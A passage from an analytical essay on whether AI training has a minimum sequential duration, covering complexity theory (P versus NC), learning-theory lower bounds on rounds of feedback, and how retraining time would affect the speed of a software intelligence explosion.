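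Another argument for a long delay is that records of long projects are scarce. A published paper describes the experiments that worked and leaves out most of the failures, discussions and changes of plan. A model therefore has few complete examples to imitate, and it can't generate good ones for work it can't yet do. Scarce data also affects how long practice tasks should be. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) includes a theoretical analysis in which an intermediate length can be best when expert examples are few. In that analysis, the best length stays the same or increases as the number of examples grows.

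A company could pay people to record their work. Recording 10,000 six-month projects at once would take six months and a lot of money, but only one round. Existing short data can also replace some of the long data. Motwani and colleagues found that a curriculum with somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones reached about the same accuracy as an even mixture, though it needed more training. The extra training may add updates, but most would use short attempts.

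### A project that goes wrong in the fifth month

A harder case is an agent with six months to develop a longer-lasting battery. In the first week, it tests three chemical additives for two days and mistakenly trusts the result, choosing the one that does best. It spends the next four months refining the recipe while test batteries charge and discharge in a laboratory. In the fifth month, the batteries begin to swell because the additive slowly breaks down.

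Splitting the rollout into chunks would not help, since the batteries age just as slowly. Subgoals could make matters worse, because rewarding the agent for finding an additive that passes the two-day test would reinforce the mistake.

A critic would fail at first for the same reason. It would rate the choice highly until it had seen how such projects end. After one round of full-length projects, it could learn that the two-day test is a poor guide, and later agents could benefit from that lesson in their first week. Records of past battery projects might replace the first round if they included the failures.

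A chain of short problems could teach the agent about the additive only if the developer already knew that the additive breaks down. The developer could still simulate laboratories in which early tests sometimes mislead. The agent might learn caution from these simulations, but it would then have to apply that caution to real chemistry.

The remaining option, skills learned on other tasks, has the best chance of working without a six-month wait. An agent that had often been misled by early tests in hour-long software projects might keep testing all three additives. It would not know which one would fail, but it would lose less time when one did. The Sudoku experiments don't show whether this habit would carry over from software to batteries, because they tested longer versions of the same puzzle.

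## Problems that parallel computers cannot speed up much

Premise 3 covers every possible training method, so experiments with particular methods can refute it but can't prove it. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are to compute, prove results about every possible algorithm. They have found many problems that probably take a long chain of steps to solve, however many processors a computer has, and some AI researchers argue that much of what agents do is of this kind. If they are right, agents need time to carry out such tasks, but it doesn't follow that agents need a long series of updates to learn them.

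### P, NC and the circuit value problem

Theorists measure how the work grows with the length of the input, n. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. NC contains the questions in P that a parallel computer can answer very fast. Each must have a circuit whose number of gates is at most a fixed power of n and whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n. A simple program must also be able to write out the circuit for every n, which prevents hard computation from being done in advance and built into the design. When n is one million, log₂ n is about 20, so a circuit of depth (log₂ n)² takes about 400 steps.

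The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside NC. The task is to determine whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs 1, given a 0 or 1 on each input wire.

| Gate | Calculation | Result | Earliest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | c AND d | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | gate 3 AND b | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | gate 4 OR c | 1 | 4 |

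A computer with spare processors could work out gates 4 and 5 before gate 3 finishes, once for each possible result of gate 3, and choose between the answers later. This works well on a long circuit if only one wire connects each part to the next. The computer works out every part for both possible inputs at the same time, then joins neighbouring parts in pairs, so 1,024 parts take ten rounds of joining. But if 300 wires run from one part to the next, it has to work out each part for 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For deep circuits of that kind, nobody knows a method much faster than going through the layers in order.

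The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that a computer can translate every other problem in P into it using memory that grows only with log n. The translation is possible because a circuit can simulate any program, with some gates for each step. Translations that use so little memory also run fast in parallel, so a fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem would provide one for every problem in P. For this reason, computer scientists call P-complete problems inherently sequential.

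### Whether P differs from NC

Most theorists believe that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, no problem in P would be inherently sequential.

Whether P equals NC was still an open question in early December 2026, even though AI had settled many old problems in the field that year. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a complexity theorist's catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about P and NC. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP differs from VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog, the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

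Failing to find a fast parallel algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. In bipartite matching, the input is a list of who is willing to date whom, and the task is to pair everyone off. Since the 1980s, theorists had known how to do this fast in parallel using random numbers, but not without them. In June 2026 five researchers proved that the random numbers aren't needed, which puts the problem in NC (Aaronson 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). Nobody had shown that matching was P-complete, so the proof doesn't cast doubt on the conjecture that P-complete problems are not in NC.

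### Planning when chance is involved

The P-complete problem closest to an agent's work is planning in a Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a complete description of a small world: its possible situations (states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The planner has to find the best action in every state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that this problem is P-complete whether the goal is to maximize total reward over a fixed number of steps, total reward over an endless process in which later rewards count for less, or average reward over an endless process. If each action has only one possible result in each state, parallel computers can solve all three versions very fast.

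The usual way to plan a fixed number of steps is to work backwards from the last one. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, the planner adds to each action's immediate reward the average value of the states that might come next, which it calculated in the previous round. A 1,024-step plan therefore takes 1,024 rounds.

When each action has only one possible outcome, a computer can plan by joining short routes into longer ones. It finds the best two-step route between every pair of states, joins those into four-step routes, and keeps doubling until it reaches 1,024 steps after ten rounds. It needs to store only one number for each pair of states. When outcomes depend on chance, a plan for the first 512 steps leads to a mixture of possible halfway states, and there are far too many mixtures to store.

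The theorem applies to a planner that already knows how the world works, whereas an agent in training has to find out by acting. It therefore limits how fast an agent can plan, but doesn't cover how much practice the agent needs. Most real agents also see only part of their situation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning is then complete for PSPACE, a class that theorists believe to be much harder than P. For such problems, the total amount of computation is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the need to do the steps in order.

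### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to machine learning. It hypothesizes that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. The paper calls a problem inherently serial if the problem lies outside TC, which is the same class as NC. TC circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and work much like artificial neurons.

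The lowest level of TC is TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Earlier researchers proved that a single pass through a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its number of layers and numerical precision are fixed. Such a pass probably cannot follow a shuffle of five cups. A computer can combine n shuffles in pairs in about log n rounds, but the number of rounds grows with n, while the number of layers is fixed. A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out its reasoning, because it makes a new pass for every token. With enough tokens, it can solve any problem in P.

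Liu and colleagues name four kinds of problem they believe are inherently serial. One is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In the automaton called Rule 110, just eight rules set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, yet predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete. Another is predicting the motion of many colliding objects, since billiard balls bouncing off one another can imitate any computer. The other two are sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

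The case that parallel computers cannot provide much speedup is weakest for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues argue that a grade-school word problem resembles a circuit of arithmetic operations, each of which needs earlier results. But arithmetic steps can often be combined. For example, multiplying by 3 and adding 2, then multiplying by 5 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 15 and adding 11. A computer can therefore combine 48 such steps in six rounds, although the models in the experiment on 24- and 48-step tasks worked through them in order. More generally, Computational Complexity notes that any circuit of additions and multiplications has an equivalent with a depth of about (log n)², as long as the circuit is reasonably small and doesn't produce very high powers.

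Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored higher on math tests by writing one long chain of reasoning than by voting over several short ones with the same total number of tokens. This could be because the questions are inherently serial, or because the models have learned only a step-by-step method for solving them.

Liu and colleagues' theorem about diffusion models shows that a procedure with many steps may not need them. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image or text by removing the noise gradually, often over hundreds of steps. They prove that if one pass through the network is in TC⁰, the whole procedure can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. After T steps, the error is roughly proportional to d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which the answer can vary. If d stays fixed as problems grow, a fixed number of steps is enough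 to make the right answer the most likely one, and a majority vote among many copies removes the remaining randomness.

The theorem assumes a well-trained network and may fail if d grows quickly. It fits practice, where image quality levels off at about 300 steps and language models do about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The number of updates in a training run can be just as misleading, because larger batches greatly reduced the number of updates in the Tencent experiment.

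### A decision that parallel agents get wrong

Liu and colleagues also construct a reinforcement-learning task in which making good decisions requires inherently serial computation. The agent sees an arbitrary circuit of AND and OR gates with its inputs filled in, and a simple chain of gates that all output 1. It picks a gate from one circuit, which removes the other circuit, and may then pick one more gate per step. Its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked if all the gates it picked output 1, and zero otherwise.

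The agent's first choice therefore depends on whether the circuit contains a 1 deeper than the end of the chain. Suppose the deepest 1 is at depth 12. A perfect agent prefers a chain of 16 gates to the circuit, but prefers the circuit to a chain of 8, which shows that the depth is between 8 and 16. A researcher could test chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gates at the same time. If the agent chose well and ran fast in parallel, these tests would be a fast parallel way to estimate the depth for any circuit. But even estimating this depth roughly is P-complete. So if P differs from NC, every fast parallel way of choosing actions earns only a tiny fraction of the best possible reward on some circuits.

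Liu and colleagues conjecture that such cases are fairly common in reinforcement learning, partly because other problems, including linear programming, are also P-complete even to approximate. They do not estimate how common. They also describe ways around the theorem. An agent can reason step by step before it acts, or a developer can accept terrible decisions if they are rare. Long sequential training might also find a good strategy that a network can then carry out in few steps.

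### Models that read one step at a time

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argues that agents on long tasks need recurrence-complete networks. An agent that runs commands on a computer sees only part of what each command changes, so it has to keep track of the rest. A recurrence-complete network can apply any rule that calculates its next internal state from its recent states and the latest observation. No shortcut works for all such rules, so processing n observations with an arbitrary rule takes at least n steps in sequence. LSTMs, an older design that reads one item at a time, are recurrence-complete, but transformers are not because they read all their input at once.

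In one of Keiblinger's tests, a model had to track an agent's position in a maze without always being told whether a move had succeeded. When 64 of the move outcomes were hidden, a one-layer LSTM located the agent correctly 94% of the time, compared with 46% for a one-layer transformer and 83% for a four-layer transformer. This is the expected result if depth is the limit.

In a second test, which is harder to interpret, the models had to predict where a short program would stop when each block of code determined which block ran next. On programs with up to eight blocks, the LSTM was right 97% of the time and the best transformer 68%. But on programs with up to four blocks, a seven-layer transformer was right on 99.7% of its training examples and only 79% of new ones. It had more layers than the programs had blocks, so its errors on new programs were probably due to memorising examples rather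 than a lack of depth.

Keiblinger accepts that a transformer can keep track of its situation by writing it down, but argues that it still has to read a growing record with a fixed number of layers. Keiblinger instead proposes using a transformer to read each screen of a text editor and an LSTM to connect the screens over time. With 1,024 screens per example, each update took 20 minutes, so 4,000 updates would take about 56 days. Keiblinger expects that any ability to plan would require at least 100,000 screens per example. At the same rate, each update would take 33 hours.

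Most of that time goes to work that could be done in parallel. About 93% of the calculation goes into reading screens, and each screen can be read independently of the others. The training program handles them one at a time to save memory, but a company with enough chips could process them together. The LSTM would still need 1,024 steps in sequence, which would take about a tenth of a second if each step took a tenth of a millisecond.

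### Deep tasks and short training

Writers often conflate three separate claims: that a task needs many sequential steps, that a model can carry them out, and that training the model needs many sequential updates. A model can sometimes learn a task with many sequential steps in few sequential updates.

The circuit value problem is P-complete, but the rules for solving it are simple. A model has to know what AND, OR and NOT do, which takes ten examples (four each for AND and OR, two for NOT), and how to look up earlier results. The examples don't depend on one another, so they all fit in one batch. A model that has learned the rules can evaluate a circuit with a million gates in a row by applying them a million times. A programmer can also write the procedure by hand, so the model needs no training.

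Pretraining relies on the same difference. Liu and colleagues consider a transformer with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the text already exists, so the model can predict every token at once, and the pass takes 96 steps, one per layer. Writing a text of that length takes 96 steps for each token, or more than three million in total. Reinforcement learning loses this advantage because the model has to generate its own attempts.

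A task that needs many steps can make each attempt longer, which raises one of the two numbers in the formula for the minimum training time. The task's length doesn't determine the other number, which is how many updates or rounds have to follow one another. Liu and colleagues argue that finding a good strategy is inherently serial, since the only unbiased way to learn what a strategy earns is usually to run it step by step. Their argument concerns the length of an attempt, and thousands of attempts can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues also recommend cutting attempts short and estimating the remaining reward, which is one of the methods that weaken premise 3.

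They tried to extend their theory from trained models to training itself, but report that they found no suitable theorems and could not prove any themselves. They expect others to succeed. For now, the known limits on how many rounds of trial and feedback an agent needs come from a different field, learning theory.

Training can also take longer than the finished task would suggest. Liu and colleagues propose that sequential training can discover a strategy that works in a few steps. If so, the long chain of computation happens during training, before anyone uses the model.

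### From theorems to elapsed time

Even for carrying out a task, P-completeness is a poor guide to how long an agent will take, because it concerns the hardest inputs of each size, and typical inputs may be much easier. Theorists have long known this about NP-complete problems, which are probably harder than anything in P. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good tools now often solve or approximate practical cases of these problems, such as finding a short route through many cities.

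Agents also have shortcuts that the theorems leave out. Working out the state of a program after 1,000 edits and commands might, in principle, require following all 1,000 in order. But a coding agent can open the file, as Keiblinger acknowledges, because the computer has already carried them out. The file doesn't show everything about how the program reached that state, but the agent often doesn't need that history.

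Finding an approximate answer can be much faster than finding an exact one. Suppose an agent values each reward 10% less for every step of delay. All rewards after the first 100 steps are then worth at most about one part in 38,000 of the most it could earn, so planning 100 steps ahead is nearly as good as planning a million. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* shows more generally that when the rules of the process stay the same from step to step, the time needed to find a nearly optimal plan for H steps grows only with log H. Approximation doesn't always help, though, since the task with two circuits stays inherently serial even for agents that would settle for a small fraction of the best reward.

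Growth rates can also be a poor guide to actual running times. Working backwards through a planning problem with a million states, a handful of actions and 100 steps takes 100 rounds. Averaging over a million possible next states takes about 20 parallel steps per round, so the depth is a little over 2,000. The total work is at least 100 million operations, so parallel chips would speed it up enormously, even though this kind of planning is P-complete. An NC algorithm, on the other hand, can still be slow. With a million inputs, a depth of (log n)⁵ is about 3.2 million steps, more than it takes to go through the inputs one at a time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) similarly points out that P could turn out to equal NP because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

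Finally, complexity theory counts steps but does not measure how long each one takes. A processor that evaluates a billion gates per second finishes a chain of a billion gates in one second. A thousand rounds of eight-hour attempts take 333 days, even though a thousand steps is very few by the theory's standards. If most of those eight hours are spent waiting for a laboratory test, each attempt would take almost as long even if P were proved equal to NC.

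## How many rounds of trial and feedback learning requires

Learning theorists have proved that some tasks take many rounds of trial and feedback, even when each round contains a huge number of simultaneous attempts. The results of a round can guide only later rounds. These proofs are more directly relevant to premises 1 and 3 than P-completeness is, and they don't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NC. But they describe worst cases and assume that the learner starts with almost no knowledge of the task. A pretrained model that sometimes succeeds from the start may need far fewer rounds.

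### A combination lock

Suppose a lock has six stages with ten choices at each. It rejects an attempt at the first wrong choice and shows how many stages the attempt passed. In the first round, a learner makes ten attempts, each with a different first choice, and one of them passes the first stage. In the next round, all ten attempts begin with the correct first choice and differ at the second stage. The lock opens after six rounds and 60 attempts.

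A learner with only one round has to try all million combinations to be certain of opening a lock with six stages and ten options at each stage. Most of those attempts are wasted, because an attempt that fails at the first stage reveals nothing about the second. Only ten of the million reach the last stage. With six rounds, the learner can solve one stage per round, so every attempt tests the next unsolved stage.

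Between these extremes, two rounds of 1,000 attempts are enough, since 1,000 attempts cover every combination of three choices. In general, getting through k stages in a round takes 10ᵏ attempts, so each additional stage requires ten times as many.

Now suppose the lock shows only whether it opened. A failed attempt rules out one combination and gives no hint about the rest. The learner needs a million attempts to be sure of opening the lock, whether it makes them in one round or spreads them over a thousand. Spreading them out saves about half the attempts on average, because the learner can stop once the lock opens, but it doesn't open the lock any sooner than trying everything at once. A task with a reward only at the end may therefore need an impossible number of attempts without necessarily needing many rounds. Stage feedback cuts the number of attempts from a million to 60, but the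 learner then has to use the feedback from each stage before starting the next.

More rounds don't always take proportionally more time, either. The table shows how long the lock with stage feedback would take if each stage needed a month to respond.

| Method | Rounds | Total attempts | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every combination at once | 1 | 1,000,000 | 6 months |
| Learn three stages per round | 2 | 2,000 | 9 months |
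| Learn one stage per round | 6 | 60 | 21 months |
| Learn one stage per round, resuming from a saved position | 6 | 60 | 6 months |
| Start attempts at any stage | 1 | 60 | 1 month |

Six rounds of six-month attempts would take 36 months, but the learner can end each round as soon as it sees the result of the stage it is testing. Starting each round from a saved position just before that stage removes the rest of the delay, because the learner doesn't have to repeat the earlier stages. A developer can often copy a half-finished software project and start many new attempts from it, but can't rewind a negotiation with a customer.

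### Finding the bottom of a bowl

Convex optimization is the best-understood version of the search for weights with a low loss. The function to minimise is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) considered algorithms that can measure a function of n variables at many points per round, up to a fixed power of n. They proved that for up to about n^(1/3) rounds, no such algorithm is guaranteed to approach the minimum faster than one that measures a single point per round. Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994, using a different measure of distance.

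Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended the limit to about √d rounds, where d is the number of variables. They started from Nemirovski's function, which works much like the lock:

f(x) = the largest of v₁·x − γ, v₂·x − 2γ, …, v_N·x − Nγ.

Each v is a hidden direction, and γ is a small handicap that grows with each term. In a space with many dimensions, a point chosen without knowing a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it, so v·x is close to zero for every direction the learner hasn't found. The handicap makes the earliest of these terms larger than all the later ones. Each round therefore reveals at most one new direction, however many points the learner measures, and the learner needs every direction to get close to the minimum.

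After N rounds, the error can still be at least 1/(4√N), so getting within 0.01 of the minimum takes at least 625 rounds in the worst case. By the theorem's constants, this holds for a function of a trillion variables even with a trillion measurements per round. The number of rounds depends on the accuracy required, and halving the error takes four times as many. Parallel measurements don't help until about √d rounds, where d is the number of variables. Beyond that point parallel methods become faster, and Bubeck and colleagues describe one.

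This is the strongest theoretical support for premise 1. The minimum applies to every algorithm, even one that gets exact slopes at a huge number of points in each round, while the measured critical batch sizes apply only to particular algorithms. But theorists built the function to hide information, with sharp creases where one term takes over from another. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends the results to smoother functions and other measures of distance. None of these results gives a minimum number of rounds for a real neural network, whose loss isn't convex and whose data may contain more helpful patterns.

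Parallel measurements greatly reduce the number of rounds needed for some other problems. One is choosing a set of items whose benefits overlap, such as sites for sensors. Balkanski and Singer note that the best methods for finding a good set from n candidates once took a number of rounds proportional to n, but newer ones take about log n.

### Learning from mistakes

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. After training each classifier, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples that the classifiers so far got wrong, and trains the next on the reweighted examples. It has to train the classifiers one after another because the weights for each depend on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Developers do something similar when they choose a language model's next practice problems from those it fails.

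If each weak classifier is right with probability ½ + γ and there are m training examples, AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, takes about ln(m)/γ² rounds. Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that using far fewer than ln(m)/γ rounds requires exponentially many classifiers per round. With classifiers that are right 55% of the time and a million examples, AdaBoost takes about 5,500 rounds and the lower limit is about 280, ignoring constant factors.

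Karbasi and Larsen's proof uses classifiers that are right everywhere except in a hidden region, where they guess. Each round of the algorithm uncovers part of the region but shrinks it by only a fraction of about γ. When γ is 0.05, halving the region takes about 14 rounds. They also describe an algorithm that needs only one round but trains exponentially many classifiers.

*The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) proved that even a slight reduction in the number of rounds requires exponentially many classifiers in each round. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (2024) tightened the bounds on the trade-off between rounds and work per round. Many rounds are needed when γ, each classifier's advantage over random guessing, is small, but a few are enough if each new classifier fixes a large share of the remaining mistakes.

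### Reinforcement learning and the horizon

Neither of these results involves a task with many steps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the number of rounds depends on the horizon, measured in agent steps. They had in mind settings such as medicine, where each new strategy needs checks before use, but a hospital can then try it on many patients at once.

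They proved that, in the worst case, the number of rounds is at least proportional to

H / log_d(NH),

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, N is the number of attempts per round, and d is the number of features that describe a situation and an action. The lock follows nearly the same formula, since it takes H / log₁₀ N rounds. With 1,000 steps, ten features and a million attempts per round, the formula gives about 111. With a billion attempts per round it gives 83, so a thousand times as many attempts saves only a quarter of the rounds. (These figures leave out a constant factor.)

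An agent can't practise the later steps until it knows how to reach them. In the medical example, patients may drop out when an early stage of treatment fails, leaving too few to test the next stage. If each round can use only one strategy that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, the minimum rises to about d × H rounds. Huang and colleagues also found algorithms that come close to both limits. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes another method, which takes 2H rounds to explore a task well enough to find a good strategy for any reward someone chooses later.

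These results support premise 3 for some tasks, since they cover every learning algorithm that uses a feasible number of attempts. But a long horizon alone doesn't make learning slow. When the rules stay the same from step to step, the minimum number of rounds grows with the smaller of the horizon and the number of features, so a long task with few features may need few rounds. The bound can also weaken if attempts begin in many situations, as with a lock that lets the learner start at any stage.

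Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that can test any action in any situation without having to get there first, and that learn exactly what can happen next and how likely it is. A single round is then enough for any task with a fixed number of steps. For endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, they proved that the number of rounds has to grow with the number of features, d, but only as fast as log log d, which is about 3 when d is a trillion. The bound does not apply if the agent has a finite number of actions, or, when the goal is to find the best strategy, if the data covers the important situations. The result is interesting mainly because it shows that no fixed number of rounds is always enough, since such slow growth would hardly delay a training run.

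Noise adds few rounds as well. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) analyses tasks with a single step, such as finding the best of several options whose results vary by chance. In these tasks, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. If the options become so similar that a learner needs a thousand times as many attempts, it needs about seven more rounds, up to a constant factor.

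### What a pretrained model changes

The learner in the lock example has no idea which choices are right. If it instead guessed correctly half the time at each stage, one attempt in 64 would open the lock, and a single round of 293 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, even without feedback on individual stages.

Theorists call this head start "coverage". If a model produces the right solution with a probability of at least 1/C, somewhat more than C attempts will probably include it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner must generate at least about C responses, up to a limit that depends on how closely training holds the model to its original behaviour. This is a minimum amount of computation, much of which a company can do in parallel.

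*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang et al., 2026) describes a method that does all its sampling in one round. It generates many solutions to each problem with the original model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. A second method in the paper, based on boosting, uses several rounds and concentrates on problems the model still gets wrong. The number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error rate. With C at 1,000 and a 1% error rate, the extra rounds cut the number of attempts about 90-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors. A company with enough chips could skip those rounds and run the additional attempts instead.

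Their proofs assume that each problem has one right answer, that a program can check it perfectly, and that the model has some real chance of solving every problem. The method stops without solving a problem when the model has almost no chance of solving it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies this case in a simplified language model where training adjusts only the last layer. If the model does no better than guessing and gets a reward only for a complete answer, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If it can check after each word whether the answer is right so far, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the length. Similarly, the lock takes a million attempts in the first case and 60 in the second.

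Even a very small chance of success can grow quickly. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to say whether a list contains an odd or even number of 1s. A small share p of the pretraining examples included the intermediate steps, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out the steps with probability p, and got the right answer when they did. Otherwise they guessed, and were right half the time.

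Reinforcement learning reinforces only correct responses, so the odds that the model writes out its working roughly double with each round. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the number of rounds needed grows as log((1 − p)/p), where p is the initial share of responses that include the working. If that share is 1%, these responses become the majority after seven doublings. If it is one in a million, they need 20. The rounds must still happen in sequence, but only a few are needed, provided the pretraining data contains a few good examples.

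Learners often lack coverage of a whole long task, because the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the task's length. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same researchers, proves that a learner can start from coverage of short blocks, train on them and join them into longer ones. The proof requires that the same deterministic rule apply at every step and that the current state contain everything relevant about the past. These conditions fit arithmetic and tracking the state of a simple machine, but not a project in which an early mistake stays hidden for months.

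Existing data can also replace rounds. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (2023) shows that a learner can use this data to design one fixed exploration strategy. A single round with that strategy can be enough to find a near-optimal way to act in the parts of the task that the data covers. In the other parts, the learner may still have to explore one stage at a time.

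### Rounds and updates in practice

One result in *SKILL-KD* (2026) fits the idea that a language model with a head start needs few rounds. When an agent with 4 billion weights fails a task, a stronger model proposes a correction and the agent tries again. The share of training tasks that the agent had solved at least once rose from 58.9% to 67.7% after one round of corrections, 70.8% after two and 72.7% after three. Some retries would have succeeded by luck, so the corrections account for only part of the increase. The remaining tasks may also be the ones that require skills to be learned in order, but three rounds are too few to tell.

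A training algorithm can need many more updates than rounds of new information. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own responses and learns to match a stronger model's choices at each word. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) reports that a model trained on just one problem kept improving for hundreds of updates. Later updates closed a smaller share of the remaining gap between the two models, and this slowdown was much the same with one problem as with 17,000, so the algorithm, rather than a shortage of problems, limited how fast the model improved.

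Theorems about rounds assume that a learner makes full use of everything it has seen, so they leave out the extra rounds an algorithm needs when it learns only part of what it could from its data. These extra rounds hardly matter for short tasks, where hundreds of updates may take only a few hours. But if an algorithm needed 200 synchronous updates, each on fresh two-week attempts, training would take more than seven years, even if three rounds contained all the information the model needed.

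## What a minimum training time would do to takeoff speed

Premise 4 is that the minimum training time is long relative to the pace of AI progress. Seven years would be long by any standard, but whether three months is long depends on how fast AI is improving. This premise matters most for takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. The fastest forecasts involve a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the better software makes AI better at research, and progress accelerates with little growth in hardware.

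Published models suggest that the need to retrain AI systems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, but they assume that training runs can get shorter as progress speeds up. If runs could not get shorter, the delay would be much longer, though companies could avoid part of it by improving AI systems they have already trained.

### Five doublings or six

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson estimates the delay. The analysis starts when AI can do all of an AI company's research. Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double before its doubling time halves. He estimates about five doublings, but the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

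Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive this number from a standard economic model of research. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p describes how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Otherwise, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Davidson and Houlden set p at 0.3, so twice as many AI researchers make progress only 23% faster. If r is 2.5, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the last, and the pace doubles after five or six doublings.

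The figure of five applies only if progress accelerates, which they consider about 60% likely. At their median estimate for r, 1.2, it takes 20 doublings for the pace of progress to double.

Retraining adds a second step to each cycle. Suppose research takes nine months and training takes three. After five doublings of software, research takes four and a half months, but training still takes three. To halve the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, rather than a better model with the same amount.

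Going from five doublings to six makes surprisingly little difference. If the first doubling takes a month and the pace doubles every N doublings, the whole series takes

1 / (1 − 2^(−1/N)) months.

The total is 7.7 months when N is 5 and 9.2 months when N is 6, which is about 20% longer. Software becomes infinitely good at the end of the series, which stands in for whatever limit it would reach in practice. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises N from 1 to 2 and the total from 2 months to 3.4 months.

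Davidson and Houlden made the same adjustment in a larger model covering thousands of possible futures. Without it, they estimate a 56% chance that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 17% chance that it would compress at least ten. With it, the figures are 57% and 19%. The slight increase may be because the adjustment also lets training runs get longer when progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

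### Starting with a 100-day run

Davidson's second method gives a much longer delay. It uses a spreadsheet that starts when AI has just automated research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, better algorithms make the AI researchers more productive immediately. In the other, the company has to train the model further to incorporate the algorithms, which uses half its computing power. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity.

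| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

An initial training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long, and one of 30 days makes it take about twice as long. Davidson thinks a 100-day run makes an explosion in less than ten months unlikely, unless companies can greatly improve models without retraining them.

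The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens before the explosion. In the first, training runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so by the time software is improving ten times as fast, a 100-day run has shrunk to about ten days. In the spreadsheet, research has sped up tenfold but the run still takes 100 days. The new training also has to outweigh all the training the model already had, and after 60 days the model has had only 1.6 times as much effective training as it started with. So the spreadsheet is a better guide if AI automates research suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs, and the first method is better if automation is gradual.

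Neither method includes a fixed minimum. Even in the spreadsheet, each day of training counts for more as algorithms improve.

### If training can't get any shorter

Davidson qualifies the sixth doubling with "assuming we can parallelise training sufficiently", and warns that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. Halving the computation in a training run halves its length if the company is short of chips, but if the run spends its time waiting for agents to finish long attempts, only fewer rounds or shorter attempts would shorten it.

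Suppose a cycle consists of nine months of research and three months of training, and only the research can speed up. If research becomes f times as fast, a cycle takes 9/f + 3 months.

| Speed of research | Length of cycle | Speed of whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1 |
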